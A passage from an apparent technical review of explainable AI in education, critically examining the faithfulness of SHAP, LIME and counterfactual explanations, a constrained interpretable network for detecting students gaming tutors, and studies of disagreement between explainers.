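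So the study tested prediction, not faithfulness. It compared LIME explanations of the ordinary networks with rules extracted from the hybrid, which raises the same difficulty as the Estonian comparison. Extracting rules from an ordinary network and running LIME on the hybrid would have been a fairer test.

### SHAP and LIME against extracted rules

Hooshyar and Yang made a more direct comparison in *Problems with SHAP and LIME in Interpretable AI for Education* (2024). According to Hooshyar and colleagues, the pair compared post-hoc explanations with knowledge extracted from trained networks and found major inconsistencies in reliability and fidelity. The pair concluded that explainers such as SHAP and LIME may misrepresent how a network reaches its decisions.

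Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to testing faithfulness, because it compares explanations with something taken from inside the network. But the comparison depends on how accurately the extracted rules describe the network. If, for example, the rules match the network's output for 85% of students and LIME identifies different features, LIME may be right for the other 15%. Even for the 85%, the rules may produce the same output using different features from those the network uses.

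Rules and SHAP scores would also disagree somewhat even if both were correct, because a rule gives conditions that lead to a prediction, while a SHAP score measures how much a feature contributed to it. In the homework example, comparing the SHAP score for the missing homework with the rule "if lab, pass" would make SHAP look unfaithful even though the score was calculated correctly.

This conclusion also weakens the evidence in two of the group's other studies, where the researchers used LIME or SHAP to criticise neural networks. If LIME is unreliable for networks that predict student performance, its scores are weak evidence that the ordinary networks in the game study relied on cheese. The Estonian network's use of gender is also uncertain if SHAP is unreliable.

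### Responsible-DKT

The group's 2026 model, Responsible-DKT, applies the neural-symbolic approach to knowledge tracing. It adds rules about mastery and non-mastery to deep knowledge tracing (DKT), in which a neural network updates an internal state after each answer and predicts the next. For example, repeated wrong answers count as a sign that a student has not mastered a skill. Hooshyar and colleagues tested the model on records of Grade 6 pupils learning mathematics, collected in September 2021.

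They report an AUC above 0.80 with only 10% of the training data and up to 0.90 overall, an improvement of up to 13% over a standard DKT network and a neural-symbolic model without the injected rules. The second comparison improves on the earlier studies because it helps to separate the benefit of the rules from that of the architecture.

Responsible-DKT also made smaller errors early and midway through a pupil's sequence of answers, and its predictions less often moved in the wrong direction, such as down after a correct answer. This makes its behaviour more plausible to a teacher, but it does not show that an explanation of any particular prediction is faithful, since a network could learn to adjust its predictions in the right direction for reasons nobody can interpret.

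Hooshyar and colleagues call the model intrinsically interpretable because each prediction has its own computation graph, built by applying the rules to that pupil's answers. People can use the graph to trace which rules contributed, and the researchers found this way that non-mastery patterns influenced the updates more than mastery patterns did. If the graph contains every step of the calculation, it is a complete record of the prediction, like a path through a decision tree.

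Even if the graph were complete, it would still be unclear how a teacher should read it. A node labelled "non-mastery" gets its name from the injected rule, but its effect depends on weights learned from data, as with the "skills" unit in the game. One useful test would be to give people the graph for one pupil and ask them to predict how the output would change if a particular answer had been wrong. Another would be to remove a rule's contribution from the graph and check whether the prediction changes by as much as the explanation implies. The AUC, the early errors and the direction of the updates do not show whether the graph would pass either test.

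## A case study with expert rules and a constrained neural network

Research on gaming the system allows a closer comparison than the studies of Estonian pupils or AutoThinking players. Since 2008, researchers have built four main detectors from one set of labelled student actions. One consists of patterns that an expert helped write down. Another is a neural network whose designers constrained it to learn patterns in nearly the same format, so these two detectors differ mainly in the source and number of their patterns.

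### Thirteen patterns from one expert

The data are the logs of the 59 Cognitive Tutor Algebra students. An expert reviewed 10,397 clips, or short sequences of actions, from these logs and marked 708 as gaming. In *Cross-System Transfer of Machine Learned and Knowledge Engineered Models*, Paquette, Baker and colleagues (2015) describe how researchers divided the logs of 12 lessons into clips of at least five actions. If a clip lasted less than 20 seconds, the researchers added five actions at a time until it reached that length. The clips showed the expert the time of each action, the step of the problem, what the student entered and how the program assessed it. In earlier training, her agreement with another expert had exceeded a kappa of 0.6.

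To find out how she reached these judgements, the researchers coded clips alongside her, had her think aloud and interviewed her. They identified 19 signs that she relied on. For example, she interpreted a short pause before an answer as a guess, and she was suspicious of two similar answers in a row. The researchers then combined the signs into 13 patterns of two to four actions. In one, a student enters a wrong answer and then quickly tries it in a different step of the problem, where it is also wrong. The detector flags any clip that contains at least one of these patterns.

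These patterns are a fully faithful account of how the detector works, but they leave out much of the expert's judgement. They agreed with her labels at a kappa of 0.430 on the clips used to develop them and 0.330 on new clips. On the new clips, they identified 53% of the gaming she had marked, and only 31% of their flags matched her labels. The same person supplied the labels and the reasoning, so disagreement between experts can't explain the gap. She may have applied her signs inconsistently or relied on things she didn't mention while thinking aloud.

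Paquette and colleagues applied the patterns unchanged to a scatterplot lesson in a tutor for younger pupils, where two other experts had labelled the clips. The patterns did surprisingly well, with kappas of 0.459 and 0.479. On ASSISTments, which is built differently, kappa fell to between 0.228 and 0.256. The patterns explained the detector equally faithfully in all three programs.

### Four detectors and two test sets

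The oldest detector is a machine-learning model from before the interviews. Luc Paquette and Ryan Baker later built a hybrid, which used the expert's signs as raw material for naive Bayes classifiers. These combine the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. The newest detector is the constrained network of Pinto and Paquette, who report these results for all four:

| Detector | Kappa | AUC | Test clips |
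|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier machine-learning model | 0.218 | 0.691 | Held-out quarter |
| 13 expert patterns | 0.330 | none (no scores) | Held-out quarter |
| Hybrid of expert features and naive Bayes | 0.376 | 0.876 | Held-out quarter |
| Constrained network | 0.319 | 0.847 | Five-action clips from that quarter |

Pinto and Paquette describe their test set as the same one, but they used only part of it. A quarter of the 10,397 clips is about 2,600, and they kept only the 2,170 with exactly five actions. Clips grew beyond five actions only when a student was acting fast, so the omitted clips are the quick ones, and quick guessing is a typical sign of gaming. The published totals imply that roughly 10% of the omitted clips were gaming, compared with about 6% of those kept. It is hard to say which detector this favours. Running the 13 expert patterns on the same 2,170 clips would give a fair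 comparison and take very little work.

The network's results are consistent with a test set containing 135 gaming clips, with 57 of them detected and 119 other clips wrongly flagged. With so few gaming clips, kappa has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference between 0.319 and 0.330 is negligible. Even the hybrid's lead is only slightly larger than one standard error.

Some other published figures for these detectors are not comparable with those in the table. Paquette and colleagues report a kappa of 0.457 for an ensemble of the hybrid type, but it comes from cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. They also report 0.24 instead of 0.218 for the earlier machine-learning model. *Towards a future with robust explainable AI in education* (Pinto, 2024) gives the number of students as 6,057, which must be a mistake, since the papers on this dataset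 all give 59.

The network is about as accurate as the expert's rules and more accurate than the earlier machine-learning model. Paquette and Baker also compared the interpretability of the older detectors. They judged the expert patterns the easiest to interpret, followed by the hybrid and then the earlier machine-learning model.

### How the network matches patterns

The network's input is a grid of 0s and 1s, with one column for each of the five actions and one row for each feature, such as "asked for help" or "similar answer". A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, along its input and measures how well each one matches the input at each position. Pinto and Paquette used 2,048 filters, each three actions wide. In an ordinary network of this kind, the weights can take any value and a further layer learns how much each filter counts for or against a prediction,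 so a person could not read either the filters or that layer.

Their solution was to add four penalties to the usual training objective:

L = L_BCE + γ₁L_bin + γ₂L_min + γ₃L_sub + γ₄L_poss.

L_BCE measures prediction error, and each γ sets how much a penalty counts. L_bin adds up |W² − W| over all the weights W in the filters. A weight of 0 or 1 adds nothing, a weight of 0.9 adds 0.09, and a weight of 0.5 adds 0.25, so training pushes the weights towards 0 or 1. A filter can then be read as a list of required features, where 1 means the feature must be present and 0 means it doesn't matter.

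L_min penalises filters that require many features of the same action, because long lists are hard to read. L_sub penalises filters that require a single action to be of two types, such as a hint request and a wrong answer. L_poss penalises other impossible combinations. For example, "searching for the last hint" occurs only with a hint request, so a filter that required both it and "similar answer" in the same action would never match.

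The penalties alone would not remove the layer that weighs the filters against each other. Pinto's slides show that an earlier prototype pushed the filters towards 0 and 1 but still passed their outputs to an ordinary layer with learned weights. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Artificial Neural Networks for Learner Modeling*, Pinto, Paquette and Bosch describe the prototype's accuracy as on par with the expert patterns. But anyone who read only its filters would not have known how much each one mattered, or whether a match counted for or against gaming.

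The 2025 network replaces that layer with one that has no free weights. The new layer divides each filter's best fit by the sum of the filter's weights. For a filter that requires 12 features, the result is 1 if the clip has all of them and 11/12, or about 0.92, if one is missing. A steep S-shaped function with a threshold near 0.99 then turns the complete match into a high value and the incomplete one into a value near zero. The output is close to the largest of the filters' values, and the network flags the clip if the output is at least 0.5.

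This works only if the weights are very close to 0 or 1. Suppose a filter has 12 weights of 1 and 10 weights of 0.02 that look like zeros. The weights sum to 12.2, so a clip with only the 12 required features scores 12/12.2, or about 0.984, which is below the threshold. Someone reading the printed filter would expect a match that the network did not make. Rounding the weights and checking that every prediction stays the same would rule this out.

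### Fifty rounds of training

These constraints made the network hard to train, so Pinto and Paquette introduced them gradually. They added the push towards 0 and 1 last, because weights pushed there too early were hard to change even when the other penalties were high. At first, an ordinary layer made most of the prediction. Its share shrank as the matching layer's share grew, and the finished model does not use it.

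Even so, learning eventually stalled. A nearly vertical step gives training almost no information about which way to move a weight, and this probably combined with the pressure towards 0 and 1. Pinto and Paquette therefore trained in 50 rounds, which they call eras, of 200 passes through the data each. After every round, they saved the filters and reset the ones that were empty or had a precision below 0.3. (A filter's precision is the share of the clips it matches that are gaming.)

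The 50 rounds produced 102,400 filters, of which 25,981 had a precision above 0.3. Many of these were carried over from one round to the next, and only 1,359 were distinct. Pinto and Paquette then dropped every filter that was a special case of another. For example, a filter that requires a hint request followed by two wrong answers is unnecessary if another requires only the two wrong answers. This left 210 patterns. They ranked these by precision on the training clips, tested the top one, the top two and so on against a separate validation set, and kept the top 132.

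The final detector is a collection of filters from many rounds of training, not a single trained network. Researchers could have used the same selection procedure on candidate patterns from any other source, and the hybrid's designers also generated many patterns and filtered them. This doesn't make the explanation of the final detector less complete, because Pinto and Paquette put the 132 patterns back into the network and nothing else in it is learned. But the result shows that training a neural network was a workable way to search for rules, not that researchers can interpret a network directly after training.

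The selection also gives the detector an arbitrary cut-off. A student whose actions match only the pattern ranked 133rd is not flagged, though a slightly different validation set might have moved the cut-off. The list of patterns faithfully explains why this detector does not flag the student, but not why the list ends there.

Pinto and Paquette take the test results as a sign that the model did not overfit, that is, learn accidents of the training data. This seems too generous. The model's kappa fell from 0.541 on the training clips to 0.380 on the validation clips and 0.319 on the test clips, and its precision fell from 0.499 in training to 0.324 in the test. The expert patterns fell less, from 0.430 to 0.330. Some of the 132 patterns are therefore probably accidents, like the eleventh rule for the Estonian pupils, although the detector as a whole still works on new clips.

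### Complete but long

Pinto and Paquette call the model fully interpretable. They mean that its learned weights have a clear meaning, capture everything the model has learned about gaming, and can support explanations that are faithful and intelligible.

The claim of completeness is largely correct. The detector flags a clip if at least one of 132 patterns matches somewhere in it, so it is equivalent to a set of 132 if-then rules and meets the definition of a rule-based model as well as the 13 expert patterns do. It therefore provides little evidence about whether explanations of ordinary neural networks are faithful, because its designers removed most of what makes such networks hard to explain.

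A student who matches a pattern is flagged whatever else they did, so the pattern's features form a sufficient set. The set may still contain unnecessary conditions. If a pattern requires both a hint request and a search for the last hint in the same action, the hint request is redundant, because a student cannot search for the last hint without requesting one. A program could remove such conditions in the same way that programs shorten redundant paths in decision trees.

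The network's score carries more information than its flag. If the network gave every matching clip one score and every other clip another, its recall of 42% and false-alarm rate of about 6% would imply an AUC of only 0.68. The reported AUC is 0.847, so the scores must also differ among clips on the same side of the threshold. Presumably a clip with 11 of 12 required features scores slightly higher than one with six. These differences can still be inspected, because the scores come from the same 132 patterns. But if a school ranked students by score, "no pattern matched" would not fully explain why one unflagged student ranked above another.

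Readability is another matter, as this comparison shows:

| | Expert patterns | Constrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 13 | 132 |
| Average number of required features | 5.1 | 12.0 |
| Range | 4 to 7 | 4 to 18 |
| Required features in total | about 66 | about 1,580 |

A teacher could learn the 13 expert patterns in an afternoon, but nobody is likely to remember 1,580 conditions, even though each is simple. The penalty on long filters was meant to prevent this. Pinto and Paquette suggest that the constraints may have been so tight that training kept reaching the same poor solutions.

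Length matters less for explaining a single flag than for explaining the whole model, because the teacher has to read only one matching pattern of about 12 features. It matters more when a student is not flagged, as in about 92% of the test clips. A pattern of three actions can start at three places in a clip of five, so a full explanation has to account for 396 failed matches. One fact often explains many of them. For example, if a student answered everything correctly, no pattern that requires a wrong answer can match. But if a student narrowly missed several patterns in different ways, the explanation may be long.

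Pinto and Paquette propose several ways to make explanations shorter or friendlier that can reduce faithfulness. They suggest listing the most common patterns or the most important features as a global explanation, which would leave out the rest of the model. They also suggest having a language model turn a pattern into ordinary sentences. Their example describes a student who looked for the last hint, made a wrong guess and then repeated an earlier attempt without reading the error message. Such a description is much easier to read than a grid of ones and zeros, but somebody has to check that it contains every condition and adds none, because a text written from the weights isn't automatically as complete as the weights themselves.

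### Patterns the expert did not supply

The network did not learn any of the 13 expert patterns. To compare its patterns with the experts', Pinto and Paquette adjusted the expert patterns to a length of three actions and counted how many cells would have to change to turn one pattern into the other. The average distance was 13.5 cells. Only three pairs were at all close, with distances of 3 or 5.

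The average is less informative than it looks because most of the network's patterns would be far from any particular expert pattern even if it had found all 13. Its own patterns differ from each other by 12.9 cells on average. The closest pairs are better evidence, and they suggest that the network learned something different. It would also help to know how often the two detectors flag the same clips. A pattern with 12 conditions can pick out a subset of the clips that an expert pattern with five conditions picks out, so the two could look different but behave similarly.

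The network's patterns can differ from the expert's and still be faithful, but the difference raises the question of whether they make sense. *Designing and evaluating a fully interpretable neural network for learner behavior detection* (Pinto, 2025) reports that a subject-matter expert confirmed most of the learned patterns as valid signs of gaming. Pinto regards this as evidence that interpretable models can help researchers discover new knowledge. The result is encouraging, but people can often find an explanation for a pattern once they see it. A stronger test would include some of the patterns that the selection had rejected, without telling the expert which were which.

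Pinto also tested the explanations on education researchers. Participants with and without a background in machine learning could use them to predict the model's output accurately (forward simulation) and to find changes that would alter it. This is better evidence of readability than the format of the patterns alone, and it fills a gap in the 2025 paper, which proposed such a test but did not run it. How far the result supports the full model depends on how many patterns each participant saw. Pinto and colleagues originally planned to vary the number of filters each participant received, to find out whether errors increased with more filters. Success with five patterns would show that people understand how matching works, but a teacher with all 132 would face a much harder search.

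### Networks that are readable in part

Other designers of neural networks for education have given up some readability for more flexibility. Pinto and colleagues mention detectors of students' emotions built as monotonic networks. Depending on the design, raising a chosen input in such a network either never lowers the output or never raises it. This guarantees the direction of the input's effect, which SHAP scores do not, but the size of the effect and the interactions between features remain hidden.

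Swamy and co-workers designed InterpretCC, a family of neural networks that limit which inputs they use for each student. One version has a gate that switches on a few features and ignores the others. In another, people first sort the features into groups, and the network sends each student's data to a few small sub-networks, each handling one group. The explanation is the list of active features or groups, which is much shorter than 132 patterns. InterpretCC also suits data such as clickstreams, for which there is no expert list of meaningful signs. Pinto and Paquette acknowledge that their own approach depends on such a list.

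A list of active features shows which features the sub-networks used but not how they combined them, so it is less informative than a pattern. It can also leave out information that affected the choice of features. Suppose a gate switches on attendance for boys and quiz average for girls. The explanation for a boy would list only attendance, which is the only feature the sub-network received. But his gender determined which feature was used, and a girl with the same record might have got a different prediction. A complete explanation would also have to cover the gate.

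A similar problem affects networks that first score named concepts and then base the prediction on those scores. Suppose one concept is "motivation", scored from 0 to 1. Training might produce scores of 0.70 for boys and 0.72 for equally motivated girls, because the small difference helps to predict the outcome. A later layer with large weights can amplify that difference and treat the two groups differently, while the teacher sees nearly the same motivation score for both. Researchers call this leakage, and they have found it in image classifiers whose concept scores can take any value in a range. The named units of a hybrid such as KBANN could have the same problem, because their outputs are also graded and training can change what feeds into them.

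Pinto and Paquette's network largely avoids leakage. Its features are fixed before training starts, so training cannot give "guess" a second meaning, and each feature is either 0 or 1, which leaves no room for small differences. But the design can't guarantee that "guess" was the right name to begin with, and neither can Bayesian knowledge tracing for its own "guess" parameter. In the network, "guess" means that the student paused only briefly before answering, and a student who already knows the step may be just as quick. If such a student slips twice and the network flags the clip, the explanation will wrongly describe the answers as guesses.

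## Studies of disagreement between explanation methods

Pinto and Paquette built a detector that people can read directly. For most neural networks, researchers have to pick a separate explainer, and they can run several on the same prediction. They can't tell whether explanations of neural networks are reliable just by checking whether two explainers pick out the same features.

### Five explainers on five online courses

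Swamy, Radmehr and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Explainers*, used logs from five courses that the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne ran between 2013 and 2015. Two were editions of a signal processing course, and the others covered geomatics, African cities and microcontrollers. After they removed the students whose early failure was easy to predict, 19,805 of 75,992 remained. For each course, they trained a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the weeks forwards and backwards. It received 42 features per week, such as the number of study sessions, so a ten-week course had 420 inputs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on passing and on failing students, was above 90% in every course.

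The slowest explainers took 30 minutes per student, so Swamy and colleagues explained the predictions for only 100 students in each course. They ordered the failing students by predicted probability and chose 50 spread evenly over the range, then did the same for the passing students. The sample therefore includes confident but wrong predictions and borderline cases as well as easy ones.

"Evaluating the Explainers" (Swamy et al., 2022) compared LIME, KernelSHAP, PermutationSHAP, DiCE and CEM. The two SHAP variants are a useful control because they estimate the same Shapley values in different ways, so large sampling error would make them disagree.

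### Turning counterfactuals into scores

DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) looks for several altered records c₁, …, c_k that reverse the prediction for a student with record x. It minimises

(1/k) Σ loss(f(c_i), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ distance(c_i, x) − λ₂ · diversity(c₁, …, c_k),

where y is the desired prediction. The first term penalises records that fail to reverse the prediction, the second penalises large changes, and the third rewards records that differ from each other. For a flagged student, one record might raise attendance from 55% to 75%, and another might raise the quiz average from 40% to 52%. A simple importance score is the share of altered records that change a feature, so attendance would score 0.75 if three records out of four changed it.

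CEM (Contrastive Explanation Method) can search for "pertinent negatives", things that must stay absent for the prediction to hold. For example, a student might be flagged only while the log contains no quiz attempts. CEM produces an altered record, not scores, so Swamy and colleagues multiplied the size of each change by the feature's standard deviation. A change of 0.2 therefore scores 0.06 for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.3, but only 0.02 for one with a standard deviation of 0.1. Some of the disagreement between CEM and the other explainers may come from this conversion rather than CEM itself.

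Swamy and colleagues also took the absolute values of the LIME and SHAP scores, which discards the direction of each effect, and scaled all scores to run from 0 to 1. If weekend study counted in a student's favour under LIME and equally against the student under SHAP, the two methods would appear to agree.

### Explanations that cluster by method

They compared the scores in three ways. Principal component analysis reduces each long list of scores to a point on a map, so that similar lists lie close together. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the features, with 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The Jensen–Shannon distance treats the scores as shares of a total. If p and q are the two methods' shares and m is their average, the distance is

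√( ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i/m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i/m_i) ),

which runs from 0 to 1. These measures can give different answers. Suppose one method gives three features 80%, 15% and 5% of the importance, and another gives them 40%, 35% and 25%. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, but the distance is 0.36.

On the map, the points clustered by explainer rather than by course. The two SHAP variants nearly coincided, DiCE was close to them, CEM was further away, and LIME was far from all the others. The other two measures produced similar results, and Swamy and colleagues conclude that the choice of explainer affected the scores much more than the course did. In the first signal processing course, the explainers' top-five lists together contained 13 different features. LIME concentrated on a few features in the second half of the course, while CEM also gave weight to the first week.

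LIME is the outlier partly because it gives nearly all the importance to a few inputs, which increases the Jensen–Shannon distance even if the other methods rank the same inputs highest. The rank correlation is also lower because it counts the order of hundreds of inputs with tiny scores, and that order may be mostly noise. Padi and colleagues note that LIME's scores also vary between runs. Running it twice on each student would have shown how much of its disagreement with SHAP comes from this variation.

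Swamy and colleagues raise a more serious possibility: an explainer may favour certain features whatever the model, which would make its scores unfaithful. But the five networks had the same architecture and features, and the courses came from one university, so the networks may have learned much the same thing. In that case, a faithful explainer should produce similar scores for all of them. Running each explainer on a network with random weights would help to separate these possibilities, because scores that barely differed from those for the trained network could not describe what it had learned.

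### A map of the course

Swamy and colleagues also looked for a standard to judge the explainers against. The instructor of the first signal processing course supplied a map of which skills depend on which, in which week 5 builds on weeks 3 and 4, and week 9 builds on weeks 5 and 6. The researchers trained new networks to predict whether a student would do better than average on the assignment in week 5 or week 9 from the student's behaviour up to and including that week. They expected good explanations to highlight the prerequisite weeks.

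For week 5, LIME, PermutationSHAP and CEM all gave some weight to week 4, mainly to how students worked on that week's assignment. For week 9, LIME highlighted weeks 7 to 9 and missed the prerequisites. PermutationSHAP gave somewhat more weight to assignment behaviour in week 6, and CEM gave medium weight to only one feature from weeks 5 and 6, the time spent on videos.

The result for week 5 is weak evidence because week 4 is also the immediately preceding week, so an explainer that simply favoured recent behaviour would pass. The explainers did much worse in week 9, where the prerequisites are three and four weeks back.

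Even a clear success would mainly be evidence about the course, because the map describes what students need to learn, which may differ from what the network uses. The network received clicks and viewing times, not measures of understanding, and it might predict the week 9 assignment well from activity in weeks 8 and 9. In that case, LIME's disregard of week 5 would be correct, and the weight PermutationSHAP gave to week 6 would be a mistake. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the network may not use the prerequisites, so agreement with the map tests only whether an explanation is plausible. They could have tested the network itself by replacing each student's data for weeks 5 and 6 with another student's and measuring how much the prediction changed.

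### Three measures of agreement

Later studies of student data use measures that Krishna and co-workers proposed for comparing explanations. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. Rank agreement is the share of the top k features that both methods put in the same position. Rank correlation, measured as Kendall's tau, is the number of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties.

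Suppose the first method ranks attendance first, quiz average second and last login third. The table compares this ranking with three possible rankings from a second method.

| Second method's ranking | Feature agreement, top two | Feature agreement, all three | Rank agreement, all three | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance, login, quiz | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Login, quiz, attendance | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | −1 |
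| Quiz, login, attendance | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |

Feature agreement is the same in every row, and it is always 1 when k includes all the features. Rank agreement is the same in the first two rows, even though the second is a complete reversal. It also depends on the number of features. Two random rankings match in one position on average, so their rank agreement averages 0.2 for five features but 0.02 for 42. Their rank correlation averages 0 in both cases.

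### Two explainers over a semester

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Student Performance Prediction*, Lu, Rajendra and colleagues (2026) tracked the output of two explainers as marks accumulated during a course. They used 244 student sequences from four semesters of a data structures course at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, each with 42 scores for activities, lab exercises, homework and exams. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) network predicted whether each student would get at least a C. After 24 assessments, it flagged 19 of the 24 test students who got below a C and one of the 43 who did not.

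Lu and colleagues used Gradient SHAP and DiCE to explain the model's predictions after each assessment, from the fifth to the last. They measured stability by comparing each method's early rankings with its final ranking, and agreement by comparing the two methods' rankings at the same point. The last column gives the approximate value for random rankings.

| Comparison | Measure | Reported value | Random rankings |
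|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient SHAP at 20 assessments and at the end | Feature agreement | Just above 0.5 | 0.48 |
| DiCE at 20 assessments and at the end | Feature agreement | About 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Gradient SHAP early and at the end | Rank correlation | 0.2, rising to 0.4 | 0 |
| DiCE early and at the end | Rank correlation | 0.55, rising to just above 0.6 | 0 |
| DiCE at up to 20 assessments and at the end | Rank agreement | About 0.38 | 0.02 |
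| Gradient SHAP and DiCE at the end | Rank correlation | About 0.2 | 0 |
| Gradient SHAP and DiCE at the end | Rank agreement | Near 0 | 0.02 |

Lu and colleagues take the rise in feature agreement towards 1 as a sign that early rankings increasingly resemble the final ones. But feature agreement must reach 1 at the end, however unstable the rankings are. After 20 assessments, all 20 are in the top 20 by definition, so feature agreement measures only how many of them are also in the final top 20. A random final ranking would put 20/42 of them, or 48%, in the top 20 on average.

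The rank correlations are more informative and suggest that DiCE is more stable than Gradient SHAP. DiCE's top five assessments also stabilized earlier. Ties in DiCE's scores may partly explain both results. If DiCE generates ten altered records for a student, a score can take only 11 values, so at least 32 of the 42 assessments must tie with another. A program that broke ties by date would produce similar rankings all semester, regardless of the network's behavior.

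Rank agreement between the two methods fell to near zero as assessments accumulated, but random rankings would show a similar decline. The fall in rank correlation to about 0.2 is better evidence that they diverged. Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.2 means the methods put about 60% of pairs of assessments in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The two methods did not converge, although each became steadier over the semester.

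### Accuracy and agreement

Explanation methods might disagree because the models are poor. Silva, Silva and Nonato (2024), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Feature Attribution Methods and Model Performance*, trained a small network on each of two datasets, one covering 269 users of an e-learning system and the other 132 first-year programming students in Brazil. They saved each network at many stages of training, then computed its AUC and the average agreement among nine explainers at each stage. They used feature agreement, rank agreement and two measures that take the sign of the scores into account.

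Agreement between explanation methods rose with AUC. The correlation between agreement and AUC exceeded 0.8 in 87.5% of the combinations of measure and k for the programming students, and in 79% for the other dataset. Silva and colleagues advise practitioners to aim for an AUC of at least 0.8 before explaining a model.

The evidence for this advice is fairly weak. The saved networks are stages of a single training run, so AUC and agreement may both rise with training time without one depending on the other. The test sets contained only about 20 and 40 students. Six of the nine explainers use gradients and rely on related calculations, so they may agree for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Comparing many fully trained networks of different quality would be a better test. High accuracy does not guarantee agreement, since the networks of Swamy and colleagues were all accurate and their explainers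 still disagreed.

Explanation methods can also disagree about a simple model. Hsu and Lu, in *Explore the Explanation and Consistency of Explainable AI in the LBLS Data*, ran SHAP and LIME on a logistic regression that predicted which of 467 programming students were at risk. Across 93 features, the average rank correlation was 0.623, so the methods ordered about 81% of pairs of features the same way. Yet their overall top-five lists had no feature in common. Hsu and Lu built the two lists differently, which may explain part of the difference, but a teacher who read only the top five would get a different explanation of the model from each method.

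In this case, the researchers could have checked which method was closer to the truth. Their model is a weighted sum of 16 components, and each component is a weighted sum of the original features. Multiplying the weights gives each feature's exact effect on the model's score before the model converts it to a probability.

### The same explainer on trees and networks

None of these comparisons shows whether explanations of networks vary more than explanations of trees. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) addresses this question by comparing SHAP explanations of different models when they predicted the same outcome, though it uses general datasets instead of student records. The average rank correlation was 0.717 between two tree ensembles, 0.552 between two neural networks, and 0.509 between a network and a tree ensemble. Explanations of two networks therefore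 differed almost as much as explanations of a network and a tree ensemble. This suggests that a network's explanation depends more on the training run than a tree ensemble's does, but it does not make the explanation unfaithful, because two networks can reach the same prediction in different ways.

In one case, XGBoost and logistic regression agreed on the income category of 200 people, but for 99.5% of them, the lists of the three most important features differed by at least one feature. Sex was often in the top three for logistic regression but not for XGBoost, so the result of a gender bias audit could depend on which model the auditor examined. That difference in results would be correct if the models really use sex differently.

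The main comparison, between trees and linear models, has some weaknesses. Thackshanaramana used exact TreeSHAP for the trees and sampled KernelSHAP for logistic regression, so the type of model and the explainer varied together. Agreement between two tree ensembles exceeded agreement between a tree ensemble and a linear model by 0.261 with SHAP but by only 0.078 with LIME. In a further experiment, which Thackshanaramana treats as the central result, copies of XGBoost with different random seeds gave identical explanations. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed probably produced the same model.

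Tree-based models of students can also differ in the features they use. *Rashomon effect in Educational Research* (2024) examined sets of accurate decision trees, random forests and boosted trees on data from the Open University. Neighbourhood deprivation and previous education were important overall, but their importance varied between courses.

### Different answers to different questions

Two explainers can disagree without either being wrong. In the homework and lab tree, one student attended only the lab, and SHAP gives her missing homework a score. DiCE, which looks for the smallest change that would reverse her prediction, would change only the lab. Both answers are correct. They differ even though the tree has only two features, so disagreement is not limited to neural networks. The tree's advantage is that anyone can read it and see why the methods differ.

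In the data structures course, the two explainers explained different outputs. Gradient SHAP explains the predicted probability, while DiCE searches for input changes that would move that probability across the threshold for flagging a student, which Lu and colleagues set at 0.793 to limit false alarms. If the instructor chose another threshold, DiCE's explanations could change even though the network and Gradient SHAP's explanations stayed the same.

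When two methods estimate the same quantity, disagreement between them is evidence of error. If KernelSHAP and PermutationSHAP gave very different scores with the same background data, at least one would be wrong. When the methods estimate different quantities, disagreement shows only that a user cannot substitute one for the other. *XALIGN* (2026) reports that data scientists often encounter such disagreements but lack good tools for understanding them, and argues that the disagreements can give insight into the model. The tree supports this, because the difference between the SHAP and DiCE results shows that homework matters for students in general but not for this student.

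### Agreement from a shared bias

Agreement between methods can also mislead. The model described earlier flags students who have no tutor and exactly one of three warning signs. For a student with no tutor and no warning signs, tutoring is irrelevant, yet it has the largest Shapley value. LIME also ranks tutoring first if its copies of the student cover all 16 feature combinations evenly and are weighted equally. Its coefficient for tutoring is then 3/8 in size, compared with 1/8 for each warning sign. SHAP and LIME would agree on the top feature because both average over students unlike this one. DiCE would disagree with them, but it would be the best guide to what could change this prediction. It would add one warning sign and leave tutoring unchanged, since that is the smallest change that produces a flag.

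People or programs that label data can also agree with each other and still be wrong. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found that language models from three families agreed more with each other than with the human consensus about students' difficulties in mathematics, and that they made errors in the same direction.

### Trusting only the shared features

Lu and colleagues propose prioritizing features that both explainers rank highly. Across the class, this produced a shortlist of five assessments, Homework 1 to 4 and Homework 6. For an individual student, the instructor would start with the assessments that both explanations name. If there are none, the instructor would choose one explanation and could check it against the shortlist. Lu and colleagues present this as a heuristic that increases confidence, not as proof that these assessments cause success or failure.

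The heuristic is reasonable for filtering out errors that affect only one method, such as sampling noise. But two methods that each picked five of the 42 assessments at random would still share at least one about 49% of the time. A study that uses this procedure should report how much more often its explanations overlap than they would by chance.

The shortlist may also reflect how Lu and colleagues trained the network. They point out that all 14 homework assignments count equally towards the grade, so grading alone cannot explain why the early ones rank higher. However, they updated the network once for each sequence length from 1 to 42. Homework 1, the second assessment, was available in 41 of those 42 updates for each student, while the final exam was available in only one, so the network had far more opportunity to learn to use early scores. Both explainers may correctly show that it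 relies on early homework, even if the reason is the training schedule rather than the importance of the first weeks of teaching.

The proposal is riskier for audits because it removes any feature that only one method finds. A developer may set a counterfactual method never to alter gender, since advice to change it would be useless to a student. Gender would never appear among the shared features, however strongly the model relied on it. An auditor should therefore investigate features that either method ranks highly, and can check them by running the model on altered records, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

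## Experiments that remove the features an explanation ranks highest

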